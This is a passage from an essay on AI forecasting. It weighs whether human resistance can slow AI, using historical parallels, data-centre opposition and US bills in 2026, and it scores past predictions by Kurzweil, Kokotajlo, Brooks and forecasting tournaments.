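The philosopher Petr Jedlička's paper of August 2026 is the fullest recent attempt to include human resistance in forecasts of AI. Jedlička accuses both Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms and Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment of technological determinism. He argues that they bring in politics, economics and culture but still treat technology as the only active force, so that society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

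He puts this in terms of feedback. In these scenarios, each harm makes the next one worse, which is positive feedback. He finds no negative feedback, in which harm provokes a response that reduces it. (This is too strong, given the countermeasures that Kulveit and colleagues discuss.)

A small model makes it clearer what is at stake. Let u be the share of all work that AI does, g its yearly growth rate when nobody objects, and b the strength of resistance:

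du/dt = u·(g − b·u)

Suppose AI's share of all work grows by 50% a year at first, and opposition cuts that growth rate by ten points for every ten percentage points of work that AI takes over. Growth then stops when AI does half of all work. If opposition cuts the rate by only five points, growth continues until AI does everything. The outcome therefore depends on the strength of the negative feedback, b, and not only on its existence. Jedlička does not try to estimate b.

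What he offers instead is a set of social mechanisms, recurring processes through which people change the course of a technology:

- *Interpretation.* People respond to what they believe about a technology. If enough customers think a bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if bad management was the true cause.
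- *Mobilisation and countermobilisation.* People whose income depends on AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", and people who lose work or autonomy could form a movement against them. Jedlička notes that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than earlier victims of machinery.
- *Path dependence.* Early choices become hard to reverse. Britain settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks by law in 1846, and decisions about open or closed AI models could last in the same way.
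- *Divergence between countries.* The United States, the European Union and China have different laws and labour markets, so AI may spread through them at different speeds and provoke different conflicts.
- *Attachment and reactance.* Some people will grow fond of AI companions and defend them. Others will feel that machines are restricting their freedom and push back, a response that psychologists call reactance.

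Only some of the factors on his list slow AI. Loyalists and fond users would speed it up, and path dependence can entrench a technology as easily as block it. The list is therefore better evidence against smooth forecasts than for the claim that resistance will succeed.

The paper's main new idea is the "social singularity". Jedlička thinks social upheaval could come before a breakthrough in technology, whereas most writers assume it would follow one. People who expect superintelligence may change their behaviour so drastically that society breaks with its past before any such machine exists. They might then speed up the technology, or prevent it and so make the forecast of a singularity self-defeating. He reserves the term for responses powerful enough to redirect how people develop, deploy or govern AI, which excludes ordinary protest and regulatory delay.

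That definition is too loose to test. Almost any important AI law redirects how people govern AI, so a reader could date the social singularity to the European Union's AI Act of 2024 or see no sign of it yet. Jedlička also leaves the timing open. He says the mechanisms might work over years or decades, and he can imagine disempowerment continuing much as Kulveit and colleagues describe until unrest erupts, seemingly without warning. A long quiet period would therefore not be evidence for or against his view.

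His evidence consists of historical analogies, which he calls "mainly heuristic", and early signs of protest: hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and the screenwriters' strike. He concedes that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI and that his framework is not a complete predictive model. A test would compare places where AI displaced many workers with places where it displaced few, to see whether opposition grew faster in the first group and whether that opposition slowed the spread of AI. The last question is the most important, and history can help answer it.

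### Looms and threshing machines

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines, mostly in 1811 and 1812. They attacked frames that made cheap stockings in Nottinghamshire, machines that finished woollen cloth in Yorkshire, and power looms in Lancashire. Many had tried lawful means first. When workers asked for the enforcement of old statutes restricting some woollen machinery, Parliament repealed them in 1809. In 1812 it made frame-breaking punishable by death and sent thousands of soldiers to the affected counties. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York.

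According to Edward Baines's 1835 history of the cotton industry, Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 100,000 twenty years later, a doubling every three to four years. The Luddites failed to stop them because the looms were very profitable, the workers had no vote, and the government wanted British manufacturers to outsell foreign ones. This case is about the closest historical parallel to Vinge's argument.

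Farm labourers did better in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830. They destroyed several hundred threshing machines that had been taking away their winter work. The courts punished them harshly too, with 19 executions and nearly 500 men transported to Australia. Yet Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in *Captain Swing* (1969), concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for many years, and judged the labourers the most effective machine-breakers of the century. Jedlička cites their book but says only that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

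The difference was largely economic. A threshing machine saved a farmer little because labour was cheap in winter and local landholders were taxed to support unemployed labourers anyway. An isolated barn was also easy to burn. When a machine is only slightly better than the people it replaces, a modest threat can make owners give it up.

### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power limited the use of a technology that already worked. Austria built a reactor at Zwentendorf, then narrowly voted in a 1978 referendum not to switch it on. The Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, cost about $6 billion but never operated commercially, because the county government concluded that residents could not evacuate safely and refused to take part in emergency planning. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from 17.5% in 1996 to about 9%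 in 2024.

Protest was only part of the reason. American utilities placed their last reactor orders of that era in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island, and cancelled every reactor they had ordered since 1975. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast, and interest rates were high. High interest rates also made opposition more powerful, because opponents could make a plant too expensive by delaying it in court, even if they lost the case. If a utility has borrowed $5 billion at 10%, a lawsuit that delays the plant by five years adds about $3 billion in interest.

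Opponents of nuclear power also had the advantage that a reactor can't move, needs many permits, and can be replaced by coal or gas. A country that gave up nuclear power paid more for electricity or polluted more, but no rival could conquer it as a result. France carried on and still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, and China is building more reactors than any other country. Resistance greatly slowed the use of nuclear power in some countries but didn't stop it worldwide. It did even less to stop nuclear weapons, where falling behind seemed much more dangerous.

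### Human cloning

Human reproductive cloning is the best evidence that prohibition can work. Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Within a year, European countries had begun to sign a treaty against cloning people, and many countries passed laws of their own. The United States never passed a federal ban, yet no verified human clone has been born there either.

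Vinge could reply that human cloning never offered much benefit. A cloned child gives its parents no advantage over other families and would take two decades to be of any use to an army. Cloning was also dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and Chinese researchers who cloned monkeys in 2018 transferred 79 embryos to get two live births. Infertile couples had safer options. So the laws forbade something that few people wanted and that most of the scientists who could have done it considered wrong.

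People kept using cloning where it was useful. Researchers have made cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells, and companies clone pet dogs. The ban held because it was narrow, as Kurzweil had recommended to Joy.

Even a well-supported norm can fail once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, against the rules of his profession. A court sent him to prison, and no wave of edited babies followed. Society could tolerate that one violation, but it might not be able to tolerate one that produced a self-improving AI.

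AI combines features of all these cases. Like nuclear power, it needs large, visible buildings. It also needs a lot of electricity, and only a few companies work at the frontier. But those companies and their governments expect an enormous advantage from it, so they resemble the mill owners more than the would-be cloners.

### Data centres in 2026

Local opposition to data centres has spread faster than any other kind of resistance to AI. Chang counted over 300 temporary or permanent restrictions from 2023 to the end of June 2026, most of them from 2026 and many in the Midwest and South (*Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, 2026). In October, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (Scripps News, 2026) put the number close to 500.

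State governments have been much more reluctant than local ones to restrict data centers. In June, *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026) found that state bills were struggling while towns and councils were winning. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August most states had at least one local pause, but governors and legislators remained hesitant to follow New York's example.

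Five hundred is a small share of the roughly 39,000 counties, cities and towns in the United States, and a developer refused by one can often go to another. Some of the communities may never have been offered a data centre. Others want better terms, and Chang describes pauses that give officials time to review their policies and negotiate benefits. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* compares the 2.3 gigawatts that the bans were delaying with the 38 gigawatts expected to come online in 2027. At that pace, 2.3 gigawatts is about three weeks' worth of construction.

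TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports a much larger figure from the research project Data Center Watch, which found that local opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter. The two numbers measure different things, since Tom's Hardware looked at formal bans and opponents can also sue, pack a zoning meeting or persuade a company to withdraw. But "blocked or delayed" is a broad category that counts a project starting six months late the same as a cancelled one.

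The larger figure is probably the better guide to how much trouble opponents cause, and the smaller one to how little their bans have done so far. Neither is evidence that frontier development has slowed. Companies that run short of computing power have to choose between serving customers and running experiments. They could protect their research by raising prices, in which case opposition would slow the use of AI first. A lasting shortage would also slow frontier development, since researchers need chips for experiments. Delay also hurts developers more than it hurt utilities in one respect, because developers' chips go out of date while they wait.

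### The midterms and the bills in Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January. A November briefing by the law firm WilmerHale describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring safety did well, which legislators seeking re-election will have noticed.

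The election has not yet slowed anything, and what it could slow depends on which bill passes, if any. Transformer compared the three main regulatory bills in December, and *Reason* and The Next Web described the other two proposals earlier in the autumn.

| Proposal | Main provision | Could it slow frontier development? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar) | Outlaws superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pauses advanced development | Yes, directly |
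| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow | Yes, if officials used the power |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Mostly release |
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets up evaluations and lets the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards | Only for models it blocks |
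| Anthropic's leaked proposal | Lets the government block a model if it proves an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Rarely |

A company that can't sell a model may still use it to do AI research, which is where an intelligence explosion would happen. A law that restricts only the release of models could therefore keep superhuman AI researchers off the market for years without delaying their development.

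Casar seems to have seen this, since in November he called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. This is fine-grained relinquishment of the kind Kurzweil accepted, and it targets the right activity. But the ban would be hard to write. AI already produces much of the code at the leading companies, so lawmakers would have to define how much help from AI turns ordinary research into self-improvement.

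Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it and the president signed it in July 2027, they would start in January 2029. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If that forecast is right, the measures would start too late to affect the event they were written for, though the delay would matter little if the gradualists are right.

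President Trump would also have to sign. He told foreign leaders in November that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that his government opposes "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported.

### Developers who ask for a slowdown

Some of the people building AI say they want to slow down, or at least to be able to. Pachocki of OpenAI wants shared safety limits. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, also discussed "pacing the frontier", though Anthropic has been speeding up. Christiano wants a pause.

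This may not be hypocrisy, since each company might prefer that everyone slow down yet expect to lose customers, staff and influence if it slowed down alone. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In November, the Center for AI Safety cited that decision in a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers collected more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

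In a joint slowdown, each side would need a way to check on the others, as Joy said of relinquishment. Pachocki suggests measuring how well models predict text, but a developer could stay within a limit on that measure and still improve its models through later stages of training, as OpenAI did before 2026.

Developers have been more willing to restrict the use of their models than to stop developing them. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The two months between the releases may have helped people repair software, but the arrangement did not require Anthropic to stop work on its next model.

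### Competition with China

Competition with China is the most common American argument against slowing down. In early November, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. This is a milder form of Vinge's argument, because it allows some restraint as long as the United States keeps its lead.

The best Chinese models with public weights are some months behind the best American models. Without an agreement, an American pause could last about that long before Chinese developers caught up, or somewhat longer if they depend on American progress for ideas.

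The American government is also trying to slow China's AI development. Since 19 November it has required licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these chips entirely. If that happened, it would be the clearest case in 2026 of a government slowing advanced AI development, although in another country. It would also weaken the argument for rapid development in the United States, because a longer lead would allow more time for caution.

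It is harder to tell whether China would join in restraint. In November, its planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards for the whole life of AI systems. The same month, an essay from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language he had seen on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not commit the government to anything, and Beijing may hope mainly that the Americans will slow down. But Vinge's assumption that governments would keep racing even if all of them were afraid has not yet been tested, because neither the American nor the Chinese government has acted as though it were very afraid.

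## How dated predictions have turned out

Governments have not yet tested Vinge's assumption, but the dates set for many other predictions about thinking machines have arrived. People who expected fast progress have mostly been more accurate than their critics about what machines can do, but neither group has been clearly more accurate about the effects on society.

### What makes a forecast scorable

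Scoring a forecast fairly requires a checkable event, a date, a probability, and a judge other than the forecaster. The forecast "AI will transform medicine," for example, has none of these.

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten of its writer's predictions, one of which gave an 80% chance that AI would not play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. That prediction seems to have failed by June, when Claude Fable finished one of the games in about 50 hours. But 80% predictions should fail one time in five, so a single miss is weak evidence against the forecaster.

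The usual measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, the score is

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. People get their best expected score by giving the probability they really believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

Superforecasters are people who consistently beat their peers in forecasting tournaments. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) cautions that tournament questions are much tidier than real problems, and whether there will be a singularity is an especially untidy question.

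### Good, Moravec and Vinge

In 1965, Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. None did, but he gave no exact probability, so his forecast can't be scored precisely. Its Brier score would be 0.26 if he meant 51%, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, and 0.81 if he meant 90%.

Moravec was right about hardware. In 1988 he expected a $10 million supercomputer to match his estimate of the brain's capacity, 10¹³ calculations per second, before 2010. Virginia Tech reached that speed in 2003 by connecting 1,100 Apple computers for about $5 million, but this did not produce human-level AI.

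In 1998 Moravec raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain to 10¹⁴ operations per second, and he expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. The best graphics cards now do, and AI has become very capable in the same decade. But a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take a single graphics card of this kind more than 3,000 years. Developers trained today's models on thousands of chips at once, so the accuracy of his date may be partly luck.

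Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. He gave no probability for this range.

### Why Kurzweil's grades differ so much

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains well over a hundred predictions for 2009 and many others for 2019. Several people have graded them, with very different results.

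| Grader | What they graded | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% | 2%, with another 12% partly correct |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 172 predictions for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| A second group of volunteers, 2013 | Predictions for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 predictions for 2019 | About 24% | About 65% |
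| Dan Luu | A list on Wikipedia | 7% | Not given |

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recruited volunteers through the forum LessWrong and published the first results in *Assessing Kurzweil*.

Some of the gap between Kurzweil's and Armstrong's assessments comes from how they treated dates. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counts predictions that were still a few years from coming true as "essentially correct", because his book gave decades rather than exact years. Armstrong was stricter, at least in the second round, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, where he told volunteers to count a prediction as true only if it was true in 2019.

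But this can't be the main reason. Only 8% of Kurzweil's predictions fall into his "essentially correct" group, and he still counts 78% as correct without them.

Most of the rest seems to come from wording. Kurzweil predicted that computers would commonly be part of clothing and jewellery, and he counts this as true partly because people clip iPods to their sleeves. He also predicted displays that project images onto the eye, and counts this as true because a few military and specialist products do so. He chose both readings after seeing the result, though neither is absurd. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* makes a similar complaint about his claim that computers would disappear by 2010. If a smartphone counts as a computer that has disappeared, much of his 2005 audience may already have owned one when he made the claim.

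Graders also divided the text into predictions differently. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's list treats this as two predictions, so a volunteer could mark the interesting half false and the obvious half true. Luu, who graded a range of futurists, used a different list, so the 7% does not reflect stricter grading of the same predictions.

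Armstrong's volunteers are a better guide to Kurzweil's accuracy than Kurzweil himself, because they weren't grading their own predictions. The 42% figure is still hard to interpret, since nobody else wrote a comparable list in 1999. The later predictions did worse. The volunteers unanimously judged five of the 2019 predictions false, and most of the five concerned virtual reality, such as routine phone calls with three-dimensional images. Kurzweil did better on software, where speech recognition and machine translation came into wide use roughly when he predicted.

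### What forecasters expected of the 2020s

Recent forecasts are easier to score because many include probabilities. In 2022 a tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, including AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the first results. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025, which gives the two groups Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

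On three other AI tests, superforecasters assigned probabilities of 7% to 20% to the results that occurred, while experts assigned 21% to 44%. Superforecasters were too optimistic about at least one other technology, though. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Forecasters showed the same weakness in an earlier contest, which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

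In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasters' accuracy over about 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, but it happened in 2026.

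Leaders of AI companies erred the other way, predicting advances too early, but Todd thinks they were only a little off. When they predicted something within six months, someone who expected it in six to 18 months would have done well. That is a generous reading of "a little", because it allows advances to take up to three times as long as predicted. If the same ratio applied to a ten-year forecast of a singularity, the change could take 30 years, which would be quite close to gradualism.

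### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year story called *What 2026 Looks Like*. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024 and finds 19 totally correct, nine partly correct or ambiguous, and seven wrong. Accuracy was lower for later years, falling from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024.

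Kokotajlo expected AI companies to shift from making models bigger to letting them run longer before answering, which is roughly what happened with reasoning models. He also foresaw American restrictions on chip sales to China, though he predicted them for 2024 and they came in 2022. In an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he said he had expected new chip factories too soon. He had also expected a flood of AI propaganda, with liberals and conservatives ending up on separate versions of the internet. He thinks he was probably wrong about this, although he points out that nobody outside the platforms can measure propaganda well.

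*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was his second attempt, this time with colleagues. They graded its first months in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* and put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event set ten months into the scenario would take about 15 months. They first averaged within categories, because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. Counting each prediction equally would have raised the mean to 75% and the median to 84%.

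By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they are pleased with the scenario's early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", but less pleased with its account of the middle of the year, when the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects. Their largest numerical error was overestimating public attention to AI, at least on the survey they had chosen. The scenario underestimated revenue, giving the leading company $38 billion a year in September 2026, while by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

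The forecasters made all of these assessments themselves, but an outside tracker found similarly mixed results. *AI 2027 Tracker*, which follows 53 of the predictions, reported in April that most computing and benchmark milestones were late, while AI's ability to find unknown security flaws had arrived about a year early.

The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, so an error on that measure matters more than most others. In early 2026, the scenario's writers put progress on this measure at only 17% of the predicted pace. In a discussion at the newsletter Second Thoughts, they explained that they had overestimated the starting level, and that the rise since then was about as steep as expected. METR's later findings at Anthropic make this explanation more plausible, but overestimating the starting level was still a bad error.

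Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* treated Kokotajlo's move to later dates as a defeat for the whole idea. Kokotajlo has since moved the dates earlier. Neither revision shows whether the forecast was right, since that depends on what happens.

### What the sceptics predicted

The roboticist Rodney Brooks is one of the few sceptics who have written down dates. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, some running to 2050, and promised to grade them every year. His first report was *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019).

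Many of Brooks's predictions name a year *before* which something will not happen. This gives him an advantage, because a particular invention is unlikely to arrive in any given year. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters couldn't beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Luu found that the economist Bryan Caplan had a perfect record, mostly from betting against other people's rash claims. Such forecasts are useful correctives, but a long list of successes can obscure the one important invention that arrives earlier than predicted.

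Brooks's forecast for driverless taxis may have been too pessimistic. He predicted that no such service in a major American city would let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened one to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. One could object that it doesn't count because its cars sometimes need remote help from people. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks makes the rate of human intervention the key measure for his new forecast, which runs to 2036. He retired his old prediction tables in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), partly because many things had gone in directions nobody expected.

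Narayanan and Kapoor have made fewer predictions that anyone can score. Their 2025 essay predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A clear result could refute these predictions, but they have no date, so they can never be fully confirmed. Whether strong AGI is in wide use by 2035 is a better test, though a slow one. A prediction such as "AI will assist less than 10% of working hours in 2027" would let readers check the theory much sooner.

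### Capability and social effects

| Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | |
| Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% chance of AI Olympiad gold by 2025 | Happened in July 2025 | Too slow |
| AI researchers, 2024: a major open maths problem solved around 2054 | Happened in 2026 | Too slow |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: useful AI assistants by 2026 | Happened | None |
| *AI 2027*: benchmarks and computing power | Mostly late by April 2026 | Too fast |
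| **Social effects** | | |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: AI propaganda splits the internet by 2026 | Did not happen | Too much change |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: no GDP growth from AI by 2026 | No large effect so far | None, or very small |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too little change |
| *AI 2027*: public attention to AI | Lower on the chosen survey | Too much change |

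People who took superintelligence seriously have the better record of predicting AI capabilities. Williams, who doubts that superintelligence will arrive soon, agrees. But it would be unfair to attribute the superforecasters' mistakes to Narayanan and Kapoor, who never said that progress in the laboratory would be slow.

The social predictions are much less useful for telling the camps apart, because Todd and Kokotajlo, like the gradualists, correctly expected an ordinary economy in 2026. AI revenue has grown faster than either superforecasters or *AI 2027* expected, which counts against the view that businesses would be slow to pay for AI.

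It may be better to separate predictions about software from those about the physical world. Forecasters underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics and coding but overestimated it in life extension, chip factories and carbon capture. Kokotajlo disputes that people with his views generally overestimate physical change. He says chip factories were only one case, and that he correctly expected no boom in self-driving cars. That is a fair defense of his own record, but Kurzweil's predictions about medicine and virtual reality fit the pattern, as do the tournament's results on climate technology.

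### How far a good record can be trusted

People remember forecasts that came true. Suppose 50 writers had each published a scenario in 2021, each with a 5% chance of looking prescient by luck. There would be a 92% chance that at least one looked prescient, and people would now be quoting that one. To avoid this problem, Luu chose most of the futurists from a Wikipedia list, but found that all of them had poor records and then had to pick the successful forecasters from memory. *AI 2027* is better evidence of skill than the 2021 story because it was famous before anyone knew how it would turn out.

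The samples are also smaller than they look. If reasoning models caused most of the four missed benchmarks, those misses aren't four independent mistakes. Suppose each result is 1.5 times as likely if the singularity forecasters are right as it is if the gradualists are. Five independent results would multiply the odds of the singularity view relative to gradualism by about 7.6, but five results with one cause would multiply them by only 1.5. Some scorecards also cover few results so far. Two years after Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay predicting AGI by 2027, *Situational Awareness* (2026) could judge only four of the essay's eight main predictions, with three on track and one clearly wrong.

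Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range forecasting. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the early questions had almost no correlation with people's views about long-term risks. Forecasters with good records can also have very different expectations about AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, list the forecasting prizes that one of them has won, including first place among about 1,000 people predicting American output. Kokotajlo also has an impressive record, and in August his median date for AI that could replace the software engineers at a leading AI company was November 2027.

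Gradualists and singularity forecasters expected much the same things up to now. If both groups gave an 80% chance to better coding agents by 2026, the arrival of those agents is not evidence for one view over the other. Lifland expects informative evidence before strong AGI, but thinks people will have to interpret it carefully.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he did, the superforecasters would again have been badly wrong, but that would not show how quickly the rest of society would change afterwards.
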